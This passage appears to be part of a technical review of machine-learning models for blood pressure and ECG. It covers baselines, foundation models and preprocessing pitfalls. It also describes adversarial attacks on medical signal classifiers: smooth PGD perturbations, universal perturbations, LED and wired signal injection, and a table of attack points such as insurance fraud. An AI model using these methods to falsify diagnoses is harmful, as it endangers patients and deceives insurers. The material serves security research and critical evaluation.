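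The version trained on surgical patients clearly beat the constant guess only on BCG, a dataset of 40 mostly healthy people. The guess has an advantage because it uses the new dataset's average pressure, which the network was not given. But a clinic could easily calculate that average from its cuff readings.

Versions trained only on intensive-care patients did far worse, with systolic errors of 33 to 41 mmHg on Sensors. Moulaeifard and colleagues attribute much of the loss of accuracy on new datasets to differences in the distribution of pressures, but those differences cannot explain errors this large. The average systolic pressure was 123 mmHg in the intensive-care data and 134 in Sensors, so always guessing 123 would have given an error of only about 20 mmHg. Something in the signal evidently made the networks' estimates less accurate than that constant guess. Preprocessing could be responsible,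 or recording length, since the networks were trained on ten-second recordings and the Sensors recordings last five seconds.

Moulaeifard and colleagues also retrained the networks with more weight on pressures that were common in the new dataset. This lowered the external errors by an average of 2.7/0.9 mmHg, although nearly half of the individual results got worse. Some of the gain may come simply from giving the networks better typical values.

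### Adding age, sex and body mass index

Age, sex and body mass index are obvious inputs to add to a pulse-wave model, since arteries stiffen with age. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing PPG-Based Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Methods*, Mathew, Shen and colleagues (2026) added them to five supervised networks, using recordings from 1,103 adults with normal blood pressure. The best result came from a network called Inception, whose error fell by 21 to 23% with the three extra inputs, from 6.01/3.77 to 4.75/2.90 mmHg.

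But that test used recordings from people who also appeared in the training data. For new people, the error barely changed, from 6.39/4.31 to 6.34/4.34. Age, sex and body mass index together can help a network identify someone from its training data, and Mathew and colleagues suspect this kind of overfitting.

The restriction to normal pressures also makes the errors look small. Among the new people, blood pressure had a standard deviation of 8.8/5.5 mmHg, so a constant guess would be off by about 7.0/4.4 mmHg on average. Inception's error was roughly 10% lower than that for systolic pressure and barely lower for diastolic.

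Mathew and colleagues describe the 4.75/2.90 result as comparable to the limits of the accuracy standard. Always guessing this group's mean diastolic pressure would also meet those limits, with a mean error near zero and a standard deviation of 5.5 mmHg. Meeting the limits in people with such similar pressures is therefore weak evidence that a device could detect hypertension.

### Foundation models and sudden changes

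A pretrained encoder might extract more information from the pulse wave than a network trained from scratch. *Change Point-Aware Evaluation and Re-Calibration of PPG-Based Blood Pressure Estimation* (Tae, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three PPG foundation models, fine-tuned on PulseDB, with an Inception network that had no pretraining. None of the test patients were in the models' training data.

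They also looked separately at periods when pressure was dangerously high or low. An algorithm divided each patient's arterial pressure record at the points where the pressure distribution shifted. Periods with a systolic pressure above 180 mmHg or a mean pressure below 65 mmHg counted as unstable and made up about 12% of the test recordings. The table gives mean absolute errors in mmHg.

| Model | All recordings | Unstable periods |
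|---|---|---|
| Guessing the training median | 16.48/9.75 | 21.10/11.85 |
| Inception, from scratch | 13.79/8.36 | 17.04/8.86 |
| PaPaGei-S | 13.68/8.66 | 15.81/9.12 |
| Pulse-PPG | 13.72/8.37 | 17.84/9.38 |
| AnyPPG | 14.79/8.41 | 17.40/10.03 |

Across all recordings, pretraining made almost no difference, and AnyPPG had a higher systolic error than the network trained from scratch. This result is consistent with the criticism by Guo and colleagues that contrastive training loses fine details of the wave. It does not prove the criticism, because fine-tuning could restore some of those details and the models differ in other ways.

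Errors rose in unstable periods, but the error from guessing the median rose more. In these periods, PaPaGei-S had a systolic error 25% lower than the median guess, compared with 17% lower over all recordings. It also still had a lower systolic error than Inception when Tae and colleagues balanced the training data between stable and unstable periods (15.34 against 16.40 mmHg). PaPaGei-S trains on measures of pulse shape, so its domain prior may have helped. However, Pulse-PPG and AnyPPG showed no such benefit, and the recordings came from only 279 patients.

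Calibration lowered errors much more than pretraining did. When Tae and colleagues gave PPG2BP-Net, a supervised network, a new reference reading every two hours, its systolic error was 9.3 mmHg. About six extra readings at random times lowered the error to 7.4 mmHg, and the same number taken when the pressure had shifted lowered it to 5.8 mmHg. Timing mattered less for a second calibrated model, whose error fell from 11.3 mmHg to 9.3 mmHg with extra readings at random times and to 9.0 mmHg with extra readings at the shifts.

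Those shifts were taken from the arterial record, which a wearable device does not have. A detector using only PPG found them with an AUROC of about 0.73. When this detector triggered the readings, the second model's error was 9.2 mmHg, compared with 9.5 mmHg for the same number of readings at random times. A baseline that repeats the latest reading, like the one Dias and colleagues used, would show how much of the model's accuracy comes from the pulse wave.

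Comparisons between pretrained models also do not show how far any of them improves on a constant guess. On the PTT-PPG dataset, Lee and colleagues report an error of 9.5/5.4 mmHg for RAE-PPG, which beat five other PPG models in all six training runs. *Benchmarking Generalist and Specialist Time-Series Foundation Models for PPG-Based Health Assessment* (2025) fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on another. MOMENT, a general time-series model, came first on three of the four blood-pressure measures, ahead of models specialised for PPG. So far, pretraining on pulse waves has not given blood-pressure models a reliable advantage.

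### Attacks on a numeric output

An attack on a blood-pressure model has no class boundary to cross. The attacker instead tries to push the estimate up, down or towards a chosen value. If each sample xₜ may change by at most ε, the largest shift is approximately

ε · Σₜ |∂f/∂xₜ|.

If a model guesses the same blood pressure for every input, every term in the sum is zero, and no attack on the signal can change its estimate. A model can therefore resist attacks by making little use of the signal, so a robustness score means little unless the model is also clearly more accurate than a constant guess.

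Wang and colleagues used PGD, the repeated gradient attack, to create extra training data for PITN. They looked for a small change Δ to the signal that moves the estimate as far as possible:

max over Δ of ( f(x + Δ, u) − f(x, u) )², with every value of Δ between −ε and ε.

They set ε to 0.2 on the scale of the network's input and took two steps. In their published algorithm, each step follows the gradient of the estimated pressure itself, so it always pushes the estimate upwards. The altered beats kept their original pressure labels. For the six people with wrist sensors, adding these beats lowered the RMSE from 11.4/10.3 to 11.1/10.2 mmHg.

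This small gain was in accuracy on unaltered signals, so it doesn't show that PITN resists attacks. The network has separate normalisation layers for altered beats, which it doesn't use after training. The procedure also changes the wave but not the three features, whereas tampering with a real sensor signal would usually change both.

The closest measured attack on a pulse signal targets pulse rate estimated from video. Blood absorbs light, so the colour of the face changes slightly with each heartbeat. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection* (2021), Speth, Vance and colleagues attacked RPNet, a supervised network that recovers the pulse from these changes. Their white-box attack changed each colour value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 to make the network's output follow a sine wave at a chosen rate. On videos of 11 people, the estimated rate matched the target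 almost exactly, and the error against the true pulse rose from 2 to 68 beats per minute.

The attack still worked when limited to changes a lamp could make. Speth and colleagues applied the same colour change to the whole face, only added light, and used a fixed pattern that did not depend on the person's actual pulse. Under these limits, RPNet's estimate was closer to the attack's target rate than to the true rate 93% of the time.

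They then placed a small coloured LED below the chin of each of four people. It flickered at 40, 120, 200 or 300 cycles per minute, in colours they had worked out from the attack on RPNet. They also tested CHROM and POS, which recover the pulse with fixed colour formulas instead of a trained network.

| Method | Error without LED (beats per minute) | Error with LED | Time closer to target than to true rate |
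|---|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 0.06 | 26.9 | 29.8% |
| CHROM | 0.16 | 2.7 | 5.9% |
| POS | 0.07 | 102.8 | 93.0% |

The attack on POS was a transfer attack, and it worked better than the attack on RPNet. CHROM was much more resistant, partly because it filters out rates below 42 and above 240 beats per minute. This filter is a simple domain prior about plausible heart rates, and it blocks the targets of 40 and 300. Without it, CHROM's error rose to 86. CHROM also partly resisted targets within the permitted range, so the filter cannot fully explain its resistance.

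A later dataset for remote pulse measurement, *MSPM* (2024), includes a section recorded under attack. Models trained on four different datasets had mean errors of 1.7 to 12.9 on the ordinary recordings and 36 to 37 on the attacked ones, so the choice of training data made almost no difference under attack.

There appears to be no published direct attack on a PPG model that estimates blood pressure, whether a foundation model or an ordinary network. The video results do not establish how such a model would behave, because pulse rate depends on the timing of the beats, whereas pressure estimates from a single sensor depend on their shape, and a finger sensor is less exposed to outside light than a camera. Dias and colleagues found two similar waves at 120/75 and 150/90 mmHg, which suggests that a small change in shape might shift an estimate by a clinically important amount if the model is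 sensitive enough to tell such waves apart.

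## When a model ignores changes that matter

A blood-pressure model that gives the same estimate for every pulse wave resists every attack, but it also misses every real change in pressure. A classifier can fail in a similar way if its output stays the same when the signal changes enough to alter the correct diagnosis. This is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the output but not the correct diagnosis. Domain priors can cause this failure because many of them work by training an encoder to ignore certain changes in the signal.

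### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. Let D be the classifier and o an oracle, an ideal judge who always gives the correct label. An input x* is an invariance-based adversarial example of x if

o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x).

The definition also applies to the inner layers of a network. If one layer produces the same values for two signals, every later layer does too. So if a frozen encoder gives two ECGs the same vector, any head will give them the same output, however well it is trained.

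To find such examples, Jacobsen and colleagues built image classifiers that can run backwards. The network turns an image into two sets of numbers, z_s and z_n, and uses only z_s to choose the class. They combined z_s from one image with z_n from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second image but produced exactly the class probabilities of the first. An approximate version of the attack also worked on a standard network, so the reversible design was not the cause.

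They trace the problem to the usual training loss. The information that an image x contains about its label y splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Ordinary training increases only the first part. Once z_s predicts the label well, training does not reward the use of further evidence. Jacobsen and colleagues added a loss that removes information about the label from z_n. They proved that z_s then keeps all the information about the label when the data change, under four conditions: the whole image remains as informative as before, z_n reveals nothing about the label in training, z_n does not become more informative after the change, and z_n does not make z_s more informative when the two are combined.

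The test used handwritten digits with an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit. An ordinary network made no errors in training but misclassified 74% of the digits once the pixel was removed. The new loss reduced the reversible network's error from 57% to 35%.

### When robustness training adds to the problem

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers changes within a perturbation budget ε. The smallest change that alters an input's correct label has size ε*, but some larger change may leave the label intact. For example, a slow drift of 0.3 mV in an ECG may not affect the correct label, while an ST shift of 0.15 mV does.

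A model that is robust only up to ε* may still be fooled by the larger, harmless change, while one that is robust beyond ε* must ignore the smaller change that matters. No choice of ε guarantees protection from both errors, though some robust models may avoid them. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that finding a distance measure without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because with such a measure, copying the label of the nearest known example would always give the right answer.

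They demonstrated the problem on a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy when every pixel may change by up to 0.4, on a scale of 0 to 1. They altered 100 digits within that limit. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with human readers on only 63%, because many of the images now showed a different digit. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with the readers 12% of the time. An undefended network was more accurate than all the robust ones on images that readers had relabelled.

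Such models can still score well on ordinary tests because datasets contain features that often occur with the label but do not define it. For example, an ECG model might recognise thickened heart muscle by the T-wave changes that often come with it and ignore the voltage. These experiments used only digits, so they do not show how large the effect would be in an ECG model.

### Voltage, axis and QT interval

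Three common alterations to training ECGs can move a recording across a diagnostic threshold. The examples below calculate changes in the signals, and the risk to an encoder is inferred from those calculations.

The Sokolow–Lyon criterion, a common voltage rule for an enlarged left ventricle, adds the depth of the S wave in lead V1 to the height of the R wave in V5 or V6. A total of 3.5 mV or more is abnormal. Scaling an ECG by 1.3 raises a total of 2.8 mV to 3.6 mV, but an encoder trained to ignore amplitude learns to treat the two recordings alike. Dividing each recording by its standard deviation makes them identical before they reach the encoder. Filtering can also affect voltage, and Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues (2007) warn in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* that removing frequencies above 40 Hz invalidates amplitude measurements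 used for diagnosis.

Rotating the heart vector changes the axis, as in the 3KG example of a turn from 60° to 105°. The net QRS voltage in lead I is roughly proportional to the cosine of the axis angle. In this example the cosine falls from 0.50 to −0.26, so the QRS complex in lead I goes from mostly upright to mostly inverted.

Time warping affects the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A long interval raises the risk of dangerous arrhythmias. Doctors often adjust it for heart rate with Bazett's formula,

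QTc = QT / √RR,

where RR is the time between beats in seconds. Stretching a whole recording by 10% lengthens both intervals, so QTc rises by a factor of √1.1. A value of 440 ms becomes 461 ms, just above the usual upper limits of about 450 ms for men and 460 ms for women. If the warp stretches the QT interval but leaves the time between beats unchanged, QTc rises to 484 ms.

### Baseline correction and the ST segment

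A high-pass filter removes slow drift from an ECG, but a raised ST segment also changes slowly. After a sudden step of height A, the simplest (first-order) filter with cutoff frequency f_c gives

A · exp(−2π f_c t).

A first-order high-pass filter with a 0.5 Hz cutoff reduces a 0.2 mV step to 0.146 mV after 100 ms, while a 0.05 Hz cutoff leaves 0.194 mV. At the higher cutoff, a true ST elevation of 0.13 mV would measure 0.095 mV, just below the 0.1 mV criterion for a heart attack.

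The same filter can also create a false ST shift. A brief wave with area a, in millivolts times seconds, leaves an offset of about −2π f_c a, where f_c is the filter's cutoff frequency. A triangular R wave 1 mV high and 80 ms wide has an area of 0.04 mV·s, so a 0.5 Hz filter lowers the ST segment after it by about 0.13 mV. An S wave of the same area raises it by as much. With a 0.05 Hz filter, the shift is only 0.013 mV.

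*High-Bandpass Filters in Electrocardiography* (Buendía-Fuentes, Arnau-Vives and colleagues, 2012) measured this effect in 45 patients without symptoms. When the machine printed in real time with a 0.5 Hz cutoff, 42 of them showed false ST changes large enough to matter clinically. The ST segment rose in leads with a dominant S wave and fell in leads with a dominant R wave, as the formula predicts. The changes did not appear with a 0.05 Hz cutoff, or at 0.5 Hz when the machine processed a stored recording with a filter that delays all frequencies equally. All the recordings came from one type of machine.

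Kligfield and colleagues recommend a cutoff of 0.05 Hz for routine filters. They allow up to 0.67 Hz (equivalent to 40 beats per minute, and slower heart rates are uncommon) for linear digital filters with no phase distortion. A developer can avoid phase distortion by running a filter forwards and then backwards over a stored recording. The cutoff alone therefore does not show whether a filter is safe. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning*, for instance, uses a Butterworth filter at 0.67 Hz and describes that cutoff as recommended for diagnosis, but the recommendation covers such a filter only if it runs in both directions.

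Every model that receives a filtered signal also receives the filter's distortion. Training on artificial baseline wander might also teach an encoder to ignore ST shifts, but this is an inference.

### Abnormal rhythms rejected as noise

Many systems check the quality of a recording before they interpret it. If the check relies on what a normal heartbeat looks like, it may reject a clean recording of a diseased heart before the classifier receives it.

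Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, report a measured case from a 2022 student project. Their model uses a frozen image-recognition network and a small trained classifier to classify images of the ECG's frequencies over time. It is not an ECG foundation model. On wearable recordings graded by cardiologists, it caught 97% of the noisy recordings and passed 91% of the clean ones. They then applied it to two hospital collections that they treated as clean. The table shows results from the larger collection.

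| Label | Recordings | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but otherwise normal rhythm | 11,919 | 92.8% |
| Normal rhythm | 6,058 | 90.6% |
| Long QT interval | 110 | 75.5% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 390 | 73.3% |
| Right axis deviation | 301 | 72.4% |
| ST depression | 275 | 65.5% |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 225 | 59.1% |
| Paced beats | 265 | 57.7% |

The model rejected about 9% of normal recordings but 34% of those with ST depression. In the other hospital collection, it rejected 9% of normal recordings and 34% of those with atrial fibrillation. Mao and colleagues point out that the model's training data lacked several of the conditions on which it did poorly. The training labels may also have contributed, because they came partly from rules that compare beats with a template.

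Some of the rejected recordings may have been noisy, since nobody checked their quality for this test. A comparison with human grading suggests that noise does not explain all the rejections. The model passed 77% of a well-known arrhythmia database, whereas human graders in *Extraction of clinical information from the non-invasive fetal electrocardiogram (2016)* rated 93% of segments from the same database as good. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected their segments differently.

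Han, Heo and colleagues (2025) found a similar tendency in a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise step by step. In *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, they trained the model on clean ECGs, scored each recording by how closely the model could reproduce it, and treated a poor match as a sign of noise. On PTB-XL, the model reproduced clean recordings with abnormalities less closely than clean normal ones. They warn that choosing training data by this score could remove disease from the data and bias a model towards healthy people. Filtering pretraining data this way would carry the same risk.

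### Plausible but wrong reconstructions

A denoiser has to guess what lies under the noise, and its guess leans towards what was common in training. A simple calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose that ST levels in the training data average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 mV, and that noise adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 mV. If both follow normal distributions, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error multiplies the observed level by

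0.05² / (0.05² + 0.1²) = 0.2.

A true elevation of 0.2 mV would then come out as 0.04 mV on average, and the trace would look clean and normal. Real denoisers use the whole waveform and can do better, but they may still suppress a rare abnormality hidden by heavy noise.

Two studies of generated traces report related problems. *TFCDiff (2025)*, which introduces a diffusion denoiser, reports that extreme noise distorts fibrillatory waves, the fine ripples seen in atrial fibrillation, even though the overall trace stays intact. *Vib2ECG (2026)* reports that models that reconstruct an ECG from chest vibrations sometimes invent features. In one person's recordings, this did not happen when the input clearly showed whether and when each beat occurred.

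Kamel and Nadeem (2026), in *TrustFlow-ECG*, tested whether a second network could detect when a noisy ECG had been restored badly. They added noise to clean ECGs, which gave them a correct signal for comparison, and defined failure by errors in the waveform, beat timing and heart rate. The network detected failures with an AUROC of 0.68 when given only the restored signal, 0.85 when given only the noisy input, and 0.91 when given both signals and the difference between them. A convincing appearance is therefore a poor guide to whether a restored ECG is accurate. Discarding the riskiest fifth of the recordings reduced the average heart-rate error from 6.3 to 4.9 beats per minute, but the test did not measure missed diagnoses.

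Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Model Capacity and the Limits of Reconstruction Metrics*, addressed that question more directly by denoising ordinary clinical ECGs and retraining classifiers on the denoised recordings. On PTB-XL, a small denoiser raised the AUROC of a classifier based on handcrafted features from 0.867 to 0.877. A neural classifier scored 0.931 without denoising and 0.929 with it, a difference within the margin of error. Denoising caused no clear overall loss, but an average over five broad diagnostic classes could hide worse detection of a rare finding. On another dataset, the smallest denoiser tested lowered the F1 score by 0.025 and led the classifier to label more recordings as noisy.

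### Whether limits and labels solve the problem

Developers can reply that they keep augmentations small, which does reduce the risk, but a size that is harmless for one patient may not be for another. For example, a voltage total of 3.4 mV crosses the Sokolow–Lyon threshold after an increase of only 3%. Developers can also argue that fine-tuning on labelled ECGs restores any sensitivity lost in pretraining.

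An encoder can also learn to ignore changes larger than any augmentation used in training, because small invariances add up. If an encoder gave exactly the same vector for any ECG and a copy 5% larger, it would also give that vector for a copy 5% larger again. After eight such steps, the signal would be 48% larger and the vector would be unchanged. The effect should be weaker in practice, because real encoders are only approximately invariant and contrastive training also pushes unrelated recordings apart.

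Whether fine-tuning helps depends on where the information was lost. Fine-tuning cannot recover absolute voltage after each recording has been divided by its own spread, unless the developer supplies the original scale separately. The effect of a first-order filter is less permanent, and *Digital DC-Reconstruction of AC-Coupled Electrophysiological Signals with a Single Inverting Filter* describes a way to reverse it. If the encoder discards the information, training a new head is not enough, but updating the whole network may be. Mehari and Strodthoff's experiment gives this some support, since fine-tuning almost closed the accuracy gap caused by noise augmentation. However, its scores are averaged over 71 labels and do not isolate voltage, axis, QT or ST changes.

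Labels also work only if predicting them requires the neglected sign. In the digit experiment with the extra pixel, the network was trained with every label and still failed to learn the shapes. Tramèr and colleagues also tested augmentation with small rotations and shifts that do not change a digit. Models trained this way agreed with human readers more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

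A direct test on ECGs would change one sign at a time by a known amount, such as raising the ST segment from 0.05 to 0.2 mV, and check whether the model's disease score changes, both before and after fine-tuning. There appears to be no published test of this kind on an ECG foundation model. An ordinary AUROC cannot isolate the effect of one sign, because patients in a test set usually differ in many ways at once.

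## Smooth adversarial perturbations of the ECG

An ECG classifier can change its diagnosis even when nothing medically important in the trace has changed. Two teams showed this in 2019 by attacking supervised networks, not foundation models. An ECG is a thin line, so sharp corners on it stand out, whereas small scattered changes to the pixels of a photograph are hard to see. Both teams therefore looked for changes that were smooth as well as small.

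### Why PGD leaves square edges

Each PGD step moves every sample up or down by α, depending on the sign of the gradient, and keeps the total change to each sample within the budget ε. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu et al., 2019) used α = 1, ε = 10 and 20 steps. A sample whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore reaches the limit after ten steps and stays there, so much of the perturbation consists of runs at +10 or −10. Where neighbouring samples sit at opposite limits, the perturbation jumps by 20 within one sampling interval, which is 3.3 ms at 300 samples per second.

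The jumps add a small square wave to the heartbeat, and a doctor would probably notice it. Smoothing the finished perturbation would remove the corners, but it would also weaken the attack, because neighbouring changes in opposite directions would cancel. Han and colleagues instead made the smoothing part of the search. Their altered signal is

x_adv(θ) = x + (1/m) Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ).

Here θ is a raw perturbation with one value per sample, and ⊛ is convolution, which replaces each value by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a set of s weights that decrease with distance k from the centre in proportion to exp(−k²/2σ²) and add up to 1. The attack averages the results of m = 5 kernels, which are 5 to 19 samples wide (17 to 63 ms). PGD then adjusts θ instead of the signal:

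θ ← clip( θ + α · sign(∇_θ L(f(x_adv(θ)), y)), −ε, ε ).

L is the loss, f the network and y the correct label. The search starts from the result of ordinary PGD and runs for 40 more steps.

Because the kernel weights are positive and add up to 1, the smoothed perturbation also stays within ±ε. Smoothing turns its corners into ramps, and with the published kernels the perturbation can change by at most about 0.33ε between neighbouring samples, compared with 2ε under ordinary PGD. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to θ is the gradient with respect to the signal passed through the same kernels, so the search is biased towards changes that survive smoothing.

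### The network and the clinicians

Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings, lasting 9 to about 60 seconds, from a 2017 public challenge on detecting atrial fibrillation. Each recording was labeled as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythm or noise. They took a 13-layer convolutional network that had won the challenge, trained it on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy on the three rhythm classes was 88%.

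They then used full access to the network to attack the test recordings. For atrial fibrillation, they tried to make the network classify the rhythm as normal, an error that could leave a patient at risk of stroke untreated. For the other classes, any wrong label counted as a success. The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the recordings that the network had classified correctly.

Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, compared 250 altered recordings with their originals. On average, they judged that both recordings belonged to the same class in 98.6% of the pairs. This supports the claim that the attack did not change the correct diagnosis, at least for these four broad labels.

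The clinicians also tried to identify the altered recording in each pair. They succeeded in 95% of 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack. The preprint slightly overstates this result when it describes the smooth examples as indistinguishable from real ECGs. If the clinicians' judgements were independent, guessing would score 62% or more in fewer than one such test in a thousand. However, a doctor in ordinary practice would have no original for comparison.

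The perturbations usually still worked after small random changes. Han and colleagues made 1,000 versions of one altered ECG by adding random noise and smoothing the result, and the network misclassified all of them. It also misclassified recordings spliced from halves of two such versions. Across all the altered recordings, the network still misclassified 87.6% after noise was added. An attacker therefore does not need to reproduce a perturbation exactly, although this test covered only small random errors.

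### Measuring smoothness directly

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, first circulated in 2019, put smoothness into the attack's objective. For a perturbation δ, they defined

d_smooth(δ) = Var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁),

the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples. The attack minimises this measure together with a penalty that disappears once the network chooses a target class set by the attacker. Unlike the method of Han and colleagues, it has no fixed limit on the change to each sample.

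The measure is zero for a constant shift and for a steady slope of any steepness. Slow changes therefore score low, including some that matter to a doctor. At 300 samples per second, raising an ST segment by 0.2 mV, with a 100 ms ramp on each side, scores less than half as much as a jitter that alternates between +0.005 and −0.005 mV. The ST change could indicate a heart attack, whereas the jitter would be almost invisible. A smooth perturbation may thus change the correct diagnosis, and only a check by doctors can rule this out.

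Chen and colleagues attacked a 34-layer residual network trained on the same challenge data. They perturbed 1,300 correctly classified recordings to make the network assign each one to each of the other three classes, and succeeded 99.9% of the time. An attack that minimised the squared size of the perturbation succeeded 95 to 100% of the time, depending on the classes, but it left small consecutive peaks that hardly ever occur in a heart rhythm.

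They then ran two human studies. In the first, 57 people without medical training saw an original ECG with two altered versions and chose the version that looked closer to the original. In 81% of comparisons, the majority chose the smooth version over the version with the smallest squared change.

In the second study, three cardiologists classified 12 original and 36 altered recordings. All three gave every altered recording the same class as its original, even for the attack without a smoothness measure, so this test did not show any benefit from smoothing. Their task was also to diagnose the recordings, not to check for tampering. They noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise.

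Chen and colleagues suggest that the diagnoses were unaffected because most of the changes fell between the peaks, and cardiologists judge rhythm by the distance from peak to peak. Diagnoses that depend on the ST segment or the T wave might be more easily affected.

### Surviving misalignment and filters

The attacks described so far need the complete recording in advance. Someone who wants to interfere with a live measurement must prepare a perturbation beforehand, without knowing exactly when the recording will start or what the patient's ECG will look like. Chen and colleagues designed a second attack for this case. It minimises

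E_t[ D(t(x_adv), t(x)) ] + c · E_t[ −log P(target | t(x_adv)) ], with x_adv = x + h(δ).

The function t shifts the signal in time by a random amount, and E_t is the average over these shifts. D measures the difference between the altered and original signals, and c sets the weight of the target class. The filter h removes the mains hum and everything below 0.05 Hz, so the attack cannot rely on components that the device would filter out. A lower limit on D keeps the perturbation large enough to work on other recordings.

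The team made 120 universal perturbations, ten for each combination of original and target class. A universal perturbation is a fixed change that fools a model on many different inputs. The team added each one to 100 recordings from the original class, with 200 random shifts, and the model predicted the target class 99.64% of the time. Switching to a more conventional filter made almost no difference.

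Both filters left most of the ECG's frequency band untouched, so a monitor with a cutoff of 0.5 Hz would have been a harder test. The perturbations lasted the full 30 seconds. Shorter ones, down to 5 seconds, usually succeeded less often, though the success rate stayed high when the target was "other rhythm". The human studies did not cover this second attack, so they do not show whether people would notice its larger perturbations.

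All of these tests were run in software. Chen and colleagues proposed that an attacker could deliver the perturbation by electromagnetic interference, which had corrupted the readings of cardiac devices in earlier research, but they lacked the equipment to try it. Their simulation covered the unknown starting time, the filters, the length of the attack and unfamiliar recordings, but not the distortion of the waveform on its way into the device.

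### A test with a wire

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, tested an attack on a real measurement. Their target was a supervised network that classifies heartbeats one at a time, with an accuracy of 93.4%. Software must first find the beats, and a large perturbation can make that software detect beats that do not exist. They therefore looked for a short waveform, as small as possible, that would make the network classify most kinds of beat as a chosen arrhythmia. They called these waveforms adversarial beats.

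An audio mixer added the adversarial beats to the amplified signal from electrodes on one healthy volunteer's chest before the signal was digitized. The injecting device first read five seconds of the ECG to match the timing and height of the volunteer's heartbeat. Each attack had ten two-minute trials, with 40 injected beats per trial.

| Beat the attack imitated | Largest change, relative to a beat's height | Success in software | Success through the wire |
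|---|---|---|---|
| Supraventricular (an early beat from above the ventricles) | 19% | 65.4% | about 12% |
| Ventricular (an early beat from the ventricles) | 40% | 56.2% | about 8% |

The figures in the last column correspond to about five and three extra abnormal beats per trial. Without an attack, the network already labelled about 12 of the volunteer's 150 beats as supraventricular, so the first attack only raised the number of false alarms to 16.

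The changes were also large. On a beat 1 mV high they would reach 0.19 and 0.4 mV, and Ono and colleagues say a specialist looking at the trace would become suspicious. They attribute part of the drop in success to hardware noise and to errors in matching the length of each beat. The experiment shows that an injected signal can create false arrhythmias in a real recording, but it does not support the near-perfect success rates seen in software. It also does not test interference from a distance, because the attack used a cable and monitored the patient's heartbeat in real time.

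### Where a recording can be altered

An ECG passes from the electrodes to a recorder, often across a network, and into a file. An attacker needs a different kind of access at each stage. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported that the researchers acknowledged their attack, which produced the 74% result, would be hard to repeat on data from a real device because it needs direct access to the data.

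| Point of attack | Access needed | Who might gain | Furthest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Presence near the patient, and a perturbation prepared in advance | A patient hiding an arrhythmia; someone who wants to leave no digital trace | Interference that corrupts readings, without a crafted perturbation |
| Recorder | Hardware added during manufacture, maintenance or use | Hospital staff or a manufacturer seeking payment for unnecessary treatment | Wired injection on one volunteer |
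| Network | Ability to intercept and change data in transit | An outsider seeking money or disruption | Interception of data from a consumer EEG headset |
| Stored file | Permission to edit or submit recordings | A doctor deceiving an insurer; someone biasing a clinical trial | Software attacks on complete recordings |

Wu and colleagues note that an attack works only offline if it computes its perturbation from the whole recording. The method of Han and colleagues does this, so it suits stored files and systems that upload finished recordings. A live attack at the electrodes or inside the recorder needs a universal perturbation, which tends to be larger and easier to see.

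All the attacks above relied on full knowledge of the network as well as access to the signal. Ono and colleagues expect the makers of future diagnostic systems to keep the details of their networks secret, which would limit patients to black-box attacks. These generally succeed less often. Ono and colleagues conclude that hospital staff are the most likely attackers, since they can handle the device and might be able to learn how the classifier works.

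There are often simpler ways to cheat than perturbing an ECG. A patient could let someone else wear the electrodes, or a doctor with access to the files could submit another person's ECG. Chen and colleagues reply that an ECG is almost as individual as a fingerprint, so a system could catch a swapped recording by comparing it with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation would leave the patient identifiable. This argument holds only if the system makes that comparison.

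Adversarial attacks are most plausible when one party supplies the recording and another runs the model. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes such a scenario, in which a dishonest clinic could alter an ECG so that an approved model produces the evidence insurers already demand for expensive diagnoses. *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*, the journal version of the 2019 preprint, likewise advises particular care where someone has an incentive to cause a wrong diagnosis. None of these papers reports a real case of such fraud.

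### Later tests

Later experiments have confirmed the weakness, though its size depends on the model and the budget. Wiedeman and Wang repeated the smooth attack on the 2017 challenge data against an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are averaged. At a budget of 10, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%, a much smaller loss than in the original experiment. They explain that fooling several networks at once is harder than fooling one, but the networks in the two experiments also differed.

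The protection disappeared at larger budgets, where accuracy was 3.3% at a budget of 50 and 0.6% at 100. The two clinicians judged traces made with a budget of 10, so their results do not show that changes five or ten times as large would look natural.

The attack also works on 12-lead recordings. At the smallest perturbation budget Wiedeman and Wang tried, it cut an ensemble's accuracy from 80.3% to 29.1% on a dataset with nine diagnoses. Ordinary PGD cut it to 33.0%, so smoothing did not weaken the attack. The same budget also allows PGD to make every smoothed perturbation, so PGD must have missed some damaging ones.

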